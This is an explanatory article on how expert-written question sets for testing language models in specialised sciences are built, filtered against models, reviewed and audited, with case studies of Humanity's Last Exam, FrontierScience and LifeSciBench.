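# Expert-written question sets for testing language models in specialised sciences, and the cost of making them

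## What an expert-written question set is, and why specialised fields need one

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to what a user types. To test a model's knowledge of a science, researchers ask it questions and mark the answers. In an expert-written question set, people trained in that science write the questions and supply the answers or marking rules. Such a set is one kind of benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

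*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and split each into a task and a metric, which together represent a "phenomenon" that nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one. A benchmark's questions are always a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, so whoever chooses them has to know the field well enough to tell a central question from a marginal one.

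### What one item contains

An item in a science test includes a question, any data that come with it, such as a graph or a table, and a standard for marking the answer. The model is given only the question and data. The standard is an answer key, which is the answer that the test treats as correct, or, for longer answers, a rubric, which is a list of separately marked criteria with points. Most careful sets also store a worked solution and a subject label. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Its contributors had to give a detailed rationale for every answer, along with their name and institution. For *FrontierScience*, a set from OpenAI, scientists also recorded how hard each problem was and what had inspired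 it (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

The worked solution is mainly for reviewers. If the answer key gives only a word or number, a reviewer can only check it from memory or solve the problem from scratch. A written derivation lets the reviewer find any mistaken step.

### Three answer formats

Suppose a specialist in high-temperature superconductors wants to know whether a model is up to date on how electrons pair in cuprates. These copper-based materials carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and the current flows in pairs of electrons. In some superconductors the pairing is about equally strong in every direction, which is called s-wave pairing. In others its strength varies with direction and falls to zero along certain lines, as in d-wave pairing. For cuprates with extra electrons added ("electron-doped"), some early experiments pointed to s-wave pairing,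 but later work supported d-wave. The specialist can turn this into a test question in three ways.

| Format | What the model sees | What the grader works from |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What is the pairing symmetry of the electron-doped cuprates? (A) s-wave (B) p-wave (C) d-wave (D) f-wave | Key: C |
| Short exact answer | What is the pairing symmetry of the electron-doped cuprates? Answer with one term. | Key: d-wave, or an equivalent notation |
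| Open-ended answer | What is the evidence on the pairing symmetry of the electron-doped cuprates, and how has the reading of it changed? | Rubric: 2 points for saying that the evidence now favours d-wave; 2 for the early results that suggested s-wave; 3 for why the later experiments carry more weight; 3 for citing suitable experiments |

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, since a program only has to compare two letters, but the writer has to invent wrong options that would tempt someone with partial knowledge and are still definitely wrong. Writers often fail at this. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without showing it the question. On MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a long-standing test with exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored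 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. A model that sees the whole question may not rely on clues in the options, so these figures don't measure how inflated ordinary scores are. But when Chandak and colleagues removed the options from suitable questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points.

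When a question requires a short exact answer, a model can't guess from a list of options. The writer has to word the question so tightly that only one answer fits, down to the units. The grader only has to recognise that answer in another form, such as a fraction in place of a decimal, and a program or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) can usually do this. But many multiple-choice questions can't be converted to this format, because without their options they make no sense or have several right answers. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they filtered for this, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. The short-answer part of FrontierScience leans towards physics and chemistry because biology yields fewer questions that end in a number or an expression. The format is also poorly suited to questions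 about disputes that are still unresolved in the literature.

For an open-ended question, the writer has to set down in advance what a good answer would contain. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study of high-temperature superconductivity, includes one question for which the expert panel expected ten separate lines of evidence. The grader has to read every answer in full, recognise correct points in unfamiliar wording, and catch errors that the criteria don't cover. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) turned exam questions into open-ended ones. The original answer key was no longer enough, because an answer could differ from it and still be right, so marking required medical knowledge. The study's model judge agreed with medical experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.649, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect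 agreement. This is substantial agreement, but not enough for the model to replace the experts.

Most benchmark makers choose formats that a machine can mark. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed and human ratings in 13.0%; only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that testers who decide to automate grading tend to favour whatever a machine can easily score. In a research field, this draws them away from the questions that researchers argue about.

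### Where exam questions fall short

Using existing exams can save work, because qualified people have already written the questions and settled the answer keys. In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of the benchmarks drew on exams or other existing material. But a question with a public answer may test only whether a model recalls that answer.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Test of Time* (2025) also counts near-duplicates and text derived from the questions, such as a worked solution on a teaching site. It points out that outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because most leading developers do not publish their training data. Outsiders can, however, search the web for the questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this for 513 MMLU questions in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagging a question only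 if the search results contained both a good part of its wording and the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 18.1% of those in science, technology and mathematics.

The fact that a page is on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it, so Reddy and Karmakar also reworded 100 questions to describe the key subjects indirectly without naming them. Average accuracy across six older models fell by 7 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a language model did the rewording and may have made some questions harder or less clear, and one of the six models did slightly better on the new versions.

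A model with access to a search engine can also look up the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search the web before they answer. For nearly a quarter of the questions used from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system came across a page that gave the answer. Exam-preparation sites and forums constantly repost such questions. On MedXpertQA, a newer set, this happened with 23 of 2,450 questions. Older sets generally showed more leakage. The effect on total scores was modest. The paper puts it at up to 4%, based on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which is also a recent set.

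To detect or avoid contamination, test makers usually write new questions and keep some of them private, as a held-out set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones before. Both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience have a held-out set.

Keeping exam questions secret does not change the fact that setters write them for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, whose setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Good results on AIME would not predict results on problems with awkward numbers. Exams also cover only what a discipline teaches its students, which leaves out specialised research topics such as the pairing symmetry of electron-doped cuprates.

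### Why the writer and the grader have to be specialists

A capable scientist from a neighbouring field could write new questions that no model has seen, but might get the answer key wrong. For the pairing example, they might well find one of the early papers, see nothing wrong with it, and enter "s-wave" as the correct answer. Every model that answered "d-wave" would then lose the mark. Guo and colleagues found language models making the same mistake. Some answers cited the early s-wave evidence for electron-doped cuprates and left out the later work that had revised it, even when that work was in the collection of papers the system was searching.

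Their account of the cuprate literature explains why outsiders make mistakes. The literature runs to thousands of papers over four decades, from more than a dozen kinds of measurement, and many results seem to contradict one another. Some contradictions come from differences between materials or samples. Others remain because no theory yet reconciles the experiments, and a good answer has to report these disagreements. Relevant papers may also never use the term in the question. A specialist can recognise that an experiment bears directly on a theory the paper doesn't name, which a keyword search would miss.

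The same difficulty is worse in grading, because models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. The experts in the superconductivity study noted that the replies tended to sound authoritative, and that even subtle inaccuracies could mislead a reader from outside the field. A careful non-specialist can compare an answer with the key. The graders in Chandak and colleagues' experiment did this for 800 model answers from many disciplines. They used web search and calculators and spent over a minute on each answer on average, but could still judge it only against the key. This is enough for a short answer with a sound key, but it doesn't help when the key is out of date or when an answer makes a good point that the key omits.

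*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Models and three specialists answered questions about papers on the role of microbes in cancer. On the long answers, the models' replies overlapped with an individual expert's about as much as the experts' replies overlapped with each other. If this held widely, a model could draft reference answers in a narrow field. But an answer can overlap with an expert's and still be wrong, and the researchers needed the three specialists' answers to measure the overlap.

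Expertise does not guarantee careful marking either. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports observations of ten domain experts as they assessed answers about scholarly papers. One routinely checked the citations, and the others found false ones by accident. A project needs specialists who can recognise errors, but it also needs a procedure that requires someone to check for them.

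### The steps, and which of them take expert time

Projects differ in detail, but the work generally runs in this order.

1. **Recruit.** Organisers find people with the right specialism and persuade them to take part. This is mostly organisers' time, though in a small field the candidates are few and busy.
2. **Write.** Experts draft each question with its key or rubric and a worked solution. This is expert time throughout.
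3. **Filter.** Organisers run the drafts past current models and drop or change those that the models get right, a rule known as a difficulty filter. The runs take computer time; the rewriting goes back to the experts.
4. **Review.** Other experts check that each question is clear and its answer correct. A thorough check can mean solving the problem afresh.
5. **Run the models.** Software puts the questions to each model and stores the replies. No expert is needed.
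6. **Grade.** A program or a model judge marks choices and short answers. For open-ended answers, either a specialist reads every reply or a model judge applies a rubric that specialists wrote. If specialists do the reading, each further model adds as many answers as there are questions.
7. **Maintain.** Someone corrects errors that come to light, guards the held-out questions and replaces those that have leaked or become too easy. This takes expert time again, for as long as the test is in use.

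Tests need maintenance because they can become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. MMLU has reached this point. Several leading models score above 90, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers report no MMLU score for newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though developers may have other reasons for leaving a result out.

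Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common benchmark saturation is. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with its standard error, a measure of how far scores would typically shift with a different sample of similar questions. By that measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. This figure is rough. To stop very large tests from dominating, the calculation treats a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20, which makes it easier for a benchmark to count as saturated. A different setting moves most of the benchmarks into another band, though their ranking stays much the same. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

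## How experts write the questions and filter them against models

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam took questions from anyone who sent them in. For FrontierScience, OpenAI worked with a small group of writers chosen for their record. For LifeSciBench, a set of life-science research tasks published in June 2026, OpenAI used a larger workforce of paid professionals. Only Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience had a rule against draft questions that current models could answer.

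### Three ways to organise the writing

Humanity's Last Exam came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The Center for AI Safety's open call, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, closed in November 2024. It strongly encouraged, but did not require, writers to be PhD students or above, or to have at least five years in a technical industry job. The organisers had found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that a question is probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate can understand it. Writers of accepted questions could become co-authors of the paper and compete for a prize. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

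Each question had to be precise, solvable and hard to answer with a web search, and its answer had to be one that other experts could accept. Writers could use their own unpublished research. The organisers barred open-ended questions, matters of taste and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Each submission needed a written rationale and either a short exact answer or at least five options with the right one marked.

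Trick questions and plain calculations were also not allowed, even if every model got them wrong. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a contributor describes submitting a question on hyperfactorials, products of the form 1¹ × 2² × 3³ and so on, at their son's suggestion. All the models failed on some fairly small ones, but the human reviewers ruled the question too simple.

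OpenAI was more selective with FrontierScience. For the olympiad part, it recruited 42 people who had won medals at international science olympiads or coached national teams. Together they held 108 medals. Wang and colleagues list five competitions, none of them in biology, although the set includes biology questions. Each problem had to be at least as hard as a real olympiad problem, supply every variable and unit the solver needs, and have a number, an expression or, in biology, a short phrase as its answer. Writers could start from a known idea but had to rework it into something new.

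Forty-five scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the research part, each covering their own speciality. Each problem had to resemble a piece of a real research project and take at least three to five hours to solve. The writers also agreed not to publish their problems elsewhere. Every problem in both parts needed a full worked solution, and research problems also needed a ten-point rubric.

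Liu, Ho and colleagues describe a more centrally planned project in *LifeSciBench*. Its 173 writers all had a PhD in a relevant subject and at least two years' experience as scientists in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The team first surveyed working scientists about what they do most often and sorted the replies into seven kinds of work, such as analysing data, designing experiments and checking quality. The writers then produced 750 tasks to cover them. Each task has a prompt, any files needed and a rubric. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) compares the prompts to requests a scientist might make to a knowledgeable collaborator. In one, a scientist has received a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from another laboratory and attaches the raw sequencing data. The model has to work out what protein the plasmid is meant to produce and suggest changes that would make the protein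 soluble.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierScience | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Nearly 1,000 contributors | 42 olympiad medallists and coaches; 45 scientists | 173 paid scientists |
| Who qualified | Anyone, with PhD students and above or experienced technical staff preferred | People with a medal or coaching record; doctoral candidates and above | PhD holders with two or more years in industry |
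| What a submission contained | Question, short answer or marked options, rationale, subject, name and institution | Problem, short answer or rubric, worked solution, notes on difficulty and inspiration | Prompt, supporting files, rubric |
| Rule against drafts that models solve | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Size | 2,500 public questions, plus a held-out set | 160 public questions out of more than 700 | 750 tasks |

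An open call can bring in knowledge that organisers would never have thought to ask for. The published examples from Humanity's Last Exam include questions about a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script and a small bone in hummingbirds. But the organisers have less control over coverage. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, partly because they wanted it to, and physics makes up 9%, or about 225 questions across all its branches. FrontierScience's public research problems are split equally between physics, chemistry and biology, with 20 in each. LifeSciBench has the most even coverage of the work it was designed to test, but it is limited to the life sciences. A specialist in cuprate superconductors could not learn much from any of these sets about how well a model knows that field.

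### One question taken apart

One of FrontierScience's published biology problems illustrates the rules. It concerns splicing, in which a cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. Cells can splice many genes in more than one way, producing longer or shorter versions of the RNA.

The problem describes two experiments on a line of human cells. In the first, the cells receive camptothecin, a drug that blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I. The RNA from "gene X" then gives a product about 2,000 base pairs long, shorter than the 2,300 expected from the gene's sequence. In the second, the cells also receive another drug, trichostatin A, and there is a strong signal at 2,300 and a faint one at 2,000. The solver has to name the process that mainly drives the alternative splicing of gene X. The answer is the elongation rate of RNA polymerase, the speed at which the enzyme that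 copies the gene into RNA moves along the DNA.

To reach this answer, the solver needs to know how each drug affects the copying enzyme. Blocking topoisomerase I slows the copying enzyme because twists build up in the DNA ahead of it. Trichostatin A loosens DNA packing, which lets the copying enzyme move faster. Slow copying is associated with the short RNA, and faster copying with the long one.

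The second experiment makes the question precise. The first alone would leave several possible answers, since camptothecin also damages DNA. Trichostatin A acts on a different target and largely reverses the effect, so copying speed is the natural explanation for both results.

The answer is hard to look up because the question calls the gene only "gene X", so the solver can't search for a paper about it. The solver could still look up what each drug does, but would have to put the two facts together.

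Grading is fairly easy, because the question is about one process and the answer key is four words long. A grader could accept "the speed of transcription" without much thought. A grader who knows no biology might hesitate over "histone acetylation". It is relevant, because it is the chemical change through which trichostatin A loosens the DNA, but it doesn't match the key.

A strict reviewer could still object that the problem includes no measurement from untreated cells. The figure of 2,300 comes from a computer analysis of the sequence, so the solver has to assume that camptothecin caused the shortening.

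The hummingbird question from Humanity's Last Exam is difficult for another reason. It gives the exact position of a small bone and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. A program can grade the number, but the solver can't work it out and must either know the anatomy or find it in the specialist literature. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers deliberately included some questions based on contributors' own experiments. Neither models nor reviewers can easily look up the answers to these.

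### How the difficulty filter works

On Humanity's Last Exam, each draft had to get past a group of models before a human reviewer saw it.

1. The writer entered a question and its answer key.
2. Software sent the question to the models. Text-only questions went to six: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions with an image went to the four that could read images, which excluded o1-mini and o1-preview.
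3. The software checked each reply against the writer's key.
4. A short-answer question passed if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.
5. If the draft passed, the writer could submit it for human review. If it failed, the writer could change it and try again, or give up.

At this stage, a "wrong" reply is simply one that differs from the writer's key, which nobody else has checked.

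Lucky guesses affect the results even though the filter allows one correct answer. If six models choose at random among five options, at least two of them will be right about a third of the time. The filter therefore rejects some questions that models can only guess at. Scale Labs words the multiple-choice rule differently, saying that the models together could do no better than chance. The two versions are equivalent for six models and five options. They differ for four models, because one correct answer out of four is 25%, which is above the 20% expected by chance.

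Passing the filter means only that certain models failed the question on one occasion. A model's answer can change from one run to the next, so some questions pass because a model that could have answered them happened to fail. When the organisers ran the models used for filtering on the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5, which was released after the set, scored 25.3%.

For FrontierScience, OpenAI tested the draft problems on its internal models. If a model solved an olympiad problem, the writer had to change it. If a model scored highly on a research problem, the team discarded the problem or changed it substantially.

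The same method works on existing questions. *KMMMU* (2026) started with 68,214 questions from Korean exams and ended with 3,466, about 5%. After removing near-duplicates and questions with broken images, the team ran four models in sequence, giving each one only the questions that the previous models had got wrong. This made the set harder without experts having to write or rewrite anything.

After releasing Humanity's Last Exam, its organisers added a check for questions that are easy to look up. They ran models with and without web search and flagged any question that a model answered correctly only with search. People then examined the flagged questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Leading models scored about the same afterwards, which suggests that easy look-ups had not affected the results much.

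A difficulty filter also changes what a score means. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions that specialists in a field would naturally ask. If the organisers remove the questions it answers correctly, it will score close to zero on the rest, and a reader might conclude that it knows almost nothing about the field. LifeSciBench has a much wider range of difficulty. Liu and colleagues tested five models several times on each task. At least three of the models succeeded in half or more of their attempts on 148 tasks, while no model ever succeeded on another 171. The wider range shows more of what the models can already do, but models will soon solve nearly all of the easier tasks.

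### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam published the number of questions at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts logged | More than 70,000 | |
| Submissions that defeated the models | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | 6,000 | 46% |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 | 42% |

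The 19% is the share of attempts that passed, and one question may account for several of the 70,000 attempts. The contributor who tried the hyperfactorials often had a question rejected because one model answered it correctly, even though several others got it wrong. A writer in that position is likely to adjust the question and run it again. If each question took three attempts on average, the 70,000 attempts would represent about 23,000 questions, and 56% of those would have passed. The actual share of questions that passed could be anywhere from 19% to 56%, or beyond that range.

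The 42% is also misleading, because some of the 6,000 candidates went into the held-out set. The middle figure is easier to interpret. More than half of the questions that passed the model filter did not become candidates, because people judged them unsuitable or not good enough.

FrontierScience's writers produced more than 500 olympiad questions and more than 200 research questions. Experts picked 100 of the olympiad questions and 60 of the research questions for the public set. OpenAI kept the others as a held-out set, so the 160 public questions are not the only ones that passed review.

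### Bias against the models used as filters

Wang and colleagues expect FrontierScience to be biased against the OpenAI models they used to select its questions. Filtering against a model removes questions that it can answer but keeps questions that only other models can answer.

Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each solves 60 of 100 draft questions, including 45 that both solve. If the organisers filter with model A, they remove the 60 drafts it solved and keep 40. Model A then scores zero on those 40, apart from any it gets right by luck, while model B solves 15 and scores 38%. Filtering with model B would reverse the scores.

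The released models that OpenAI tested may differ from the internal ones used to filter the questions, which probably reduces the bias against OpenAI's models. A newer model can solve questions that an older one failed, but two models from the same company with similar training may well share some weaknesses. On the olympiad part, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76%. Because of this bias, GPT-5.2's true lead could be larger than one point, but nobody can work out how much larger without knowing how both models would have done on the rejected drafts.

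Filtering with several companies' models spreads the bias across them but doesn't remove it. Four of the six models that filtered text-only questions for Humanity's Last Exam came from OpenAI. DeepSeek R1, which was not part of the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full set. These scores don't show that R1 was as good as o1, both because they cover different sets of questions and because the organisers had already removed the questions that o1 got right.

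### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

A difficulty filter keeps a question if the models' replies don't match the answer key, whether that is because the question is hard or because the key is wrong.

Suppose experts write 1,000 draft questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound drafts, so the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. If no model happens to give the same wrong answer as a faulty key, all 50 faulty drafts survive as well. The filter adds no new errors, but because it removes only sound drafts, it roughly quadruples the error rate, from 5% to about 21% (50 of the remaining 240 questions).

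In general, let *p* be the share of drafts with a wrong key, *s* the share of sound drafts that the models solve, and *m* the share of wrong keys that at least one model matches. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is then

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)].

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Drafts with a wrong key (*p*) | Sound drafts that models solve (*s*) | Wrong keys that a model matches (*m*) | Wrong keys among survivors |
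|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 21% |
| 2% | 80% | 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 36% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 90% | 0% | 34% |
| 5% | 95% | 0% | 51% |
| 5% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| 5% | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. If writers stay as careful as before but models solve 95% of the sound drafts instead of 80%, half of the surviving questions will have wrong keys. The last row shows that the filter does not raise the share of wrong keys when models match wrong keys as often as they solve sound questions.

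Retries have a similar effect on individual writers. Suppose a writer keeps producing new drafts until one passes, and each draft has a 5% chance of having a wrong key. If models solve 80% of sound drafts, the writer needs about four drafts on average, and the one that passes has a 21% chance of having a wrong key. This is because writers usually have to replace a sound draft, while a draft with a wrong key passes at once and gives its writer no reason to recheck it.

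The assumption that no model matches a wrong key is the weakest part of the calculation. Models and experts sometimes make the same mistake. A model that relied on the early cuprate papers, for example, would agree with an outdated "s-wave" key, and the filter would drop the question. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) provides evidence for and against the assumption. It searched for faulty questions in existing benchmarks by checking where leading models disagreed with the key, expecting this to happen often when the key is wrong. But on some benchmarks, including the GSM8K arithmetic problems, it found that the percentage of faulty questions was higher than the error rate reported for leading models, so the models must have given the expected answer to some of the faulty questions. Contamination may be the reason, and it is less likely with newly written questions.

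Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect directly, though with photographs instead of science questions. (This is a different project from the superconductivity study by Guo and colleagues.) The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection in which each image is labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Other researchers had already relabelled 50,000 of them by hand and judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. Guo ran 66 image-recognition models on these photographs and kept the 1,892 that every model got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were what the maker of a hard test would want, correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no model had named anything present.

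The models often matched wrong labels. The figures imply that only about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs had a label that none of the 66 models matched. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones did, so errors were still far more concentrated among the photographs whose labels no model matched. These numbers won't carry over directly to expert-written questions. A photograph may show several objects, and a model that picks the wrong one may match a wrong label by accident. A model is much less likely to reach the same wrong number as a physicist who made a mistake in a derivation, though an accidental match is more likely if the question is multiple-choice.

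One remedy is to check the answer keys before filtering, as *KMMMU* did with its exam questions. The stricter the filter, the more thorough this check has to be. Only about 5% of *KMMMU*'s questions survived, so if 1% of the original keys had been wrong and no model had given those wrong answers, questions with wrong keys would have made up about a fifth of the final set.

Organisers can also check the questions that pass the filter, but this doesn't always work. The makers of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that had defeated a strong model, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. According to the later relabelling, the test still accepted no correct answer for 32% of the photographs they had taken from ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, another filtered set, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filter had run. When Guo had a sample checked, about 10% of the labels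 were wrong, which is no worse than in ImageNet as a whole. Anyone can see whether a photograph clearly shows a single object, but checking the answer to a research question requires another specialist.

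## How answers are reviewed, and how many are wrong

How many errors a second specialist finds depends on whether they only read the answer or work it out themselves. The three projects asked their reviewers for very different amounts of work.

### What the reviewers had to do

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had a graduate degree in their field and chose questions to review from their own subject. In the first round, each of the roughly 13,000 questions that the models had failed to answer correctly got one to three reviews. The reviewer scored the question on a standard form and sent comments, and the writer could then revise it. This round was mainly meant to help writers produce questions with one definite answer. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers picked the final questions from those that had scored well.

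Neither round required anyone to solve the question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the project's paper, reports that reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if this would take more than five minutes. In that time a reviewer can notice an ambiguous phrase or a missing unit, but can rarely find a wrong sign in a long derivation or trace a claim about anatomy to its source. The organisers acknowledge this limit in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* and give it as their reason for inviting the public to report errors after the release. They checked each report themselves and consulted the question's author where appropriate.

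FrontierScience gave its reviewers more responsibility. They read the question, the answer or rubric and the full worked solution, and had to confirm that the question was correct. Every olympiad problem had at least one review. Research problems had at least two, because Wang and colleagues consider rubrics a newer and less precise way of marking. If the writer and the reviewer disagreed, they had to reach agreement or drop the question. Experts in each subject then checked the whole collection again.

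This procedure gives any reviewer a veto. Its weakness is that the reviewer sees the writer's solution first. If the solution relies on an unstated assumption, a reviewer who makes the same assumption will find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues expect the research part to have a lower "noise ceiling" than the olympiad part, meaning that flaws in the marking will keep even an excellent solver further below full marks.

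For LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues set no limit on revisions. The average accepted task went through six rounds of automated checks and at least two rounds of expert review. Reviewers checked that the rubric rewarded only what the prompt had asked for, that the task needed more than a simple look-up, and that the facts were right. Each review had to rest on a verifiable answer or on agreement among at least 90% of the domain experts. With nine experts or fewer, agreement has to be unanimous, because one dissenter in nine lowers it to 89%. This rule keeps out doubtful answers, but it also makes it hard to include questions on which specialists still disagree, as they do on much of the cuprate literature.

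OpenAI then had a separate panel of 453 reviewers rate the finished tasks. Nearly all had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience in their field. They agreed in 98.3% of cases that a task reflected real work in the life sciences, and in 96.5% that it was grounded in suitable evidence or expert consensus. These ratings support the claim that the tasks are realistic, but they do not provide an error rate, because a reviewer can find a task well grounded without noticing that one of its roughly 25 criteria gives the wrong number.

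To estimate how many answers are wrong, someone has to solve the finished questions or compare them with the literature. Humanity's Last Exam is the best-documented case, with two audits by its organisers and two by outsiders.

### Four audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers did the first audit before the release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student objected to an answer, the student, the author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. Common problems included open-ended questions, answers that depended on how a number was rounded, and questions from authors with low acceptance rates. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set, then audited a new sample of 200. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of that size, chance could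 shift the figure by about five percentage points either way.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a much higher figure in July 2025. It had tested an agent on the chemistry and biology questions and found some of them puzzling. As The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse then checked the answers with human reviewers and AI tools. It concluded that 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects, give or take 3.7 points, had answers that peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted. The margin is a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for the reviewers' mistakes. FutureHouse had an interest in finding errors, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that disagreed with it look better, but it published examples that readers can judge.

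One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that theory predicts oganesson to be a solid, that some chemists doubt it is unreactive enough to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question is how long a single-dose glass ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the key gives one hour. FutureHouse read the American standard on sterile preparation as applying the one-hour limit only to vials, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

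The organisers responded by running a second audit, which covered biology, chemistry and health. Several reviewers looked at each question, and authors could answer objections. The disagreement rate was about 18%, and would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed.

Seven of the eleven points between 18% and 29% depend on whether one specialist's objection is enough to count an answer as wrong when the others do not object. Under the stricter rule, the two audits nearly agree, because 25% is just below FutureHouse's confidence interval of 25.3% to 32.7%.

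The largest audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions in two stages.

1. **Verification.** Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then weighed this evidence. They accepted a question only if they had positive grounds to think that both its wording and its answer were sound.
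2. **Repair.** For questions that seemed fixable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, and models offered further suggestions. In-house experts chose or combined the proposals, keeping the original purpose of the question. If they could not settle on a reliable version, they marked the question as uncertain.

The first stage passed 668 questions without change. The second repaired 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. These two groups make up 73% of the set, but not all of those questions were wrong. Experts judged the answer fully valid in about half of them, and many of the uncertain questions came from subjects such as engineering and the humanities, which the repair stage did not cover.

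Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which nobody uses when marking a model. Zhai and colleagues do not count the repairs that changed an answer, but we can estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer changed from their model scores. They report each model's gain on the whole text-only set and its gain on these changed questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, the gain on the whole set should equal the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which gives a share of 26%. Four of the six other models also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

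If the questions with images are similar, about 650 of the 1,143 repairs affected marking. The number of changed answers must be lower, because some of these repairs only fixed the question's wording or notation.

| Audit | Questions | Who checked them | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | Sample of 200 from all subjects | Students who solved each question, then authors and organisers | An objection that survived discussion | 15.4% |
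| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Experts and AI search tools | Published evidence against the answer | 29% |
| Organisers, after release | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers per question, with a reply from the author | Disagreement after review | 18% |
| The same, one-dissent rule | The same | The same | One dissenting reviewer | 25% |
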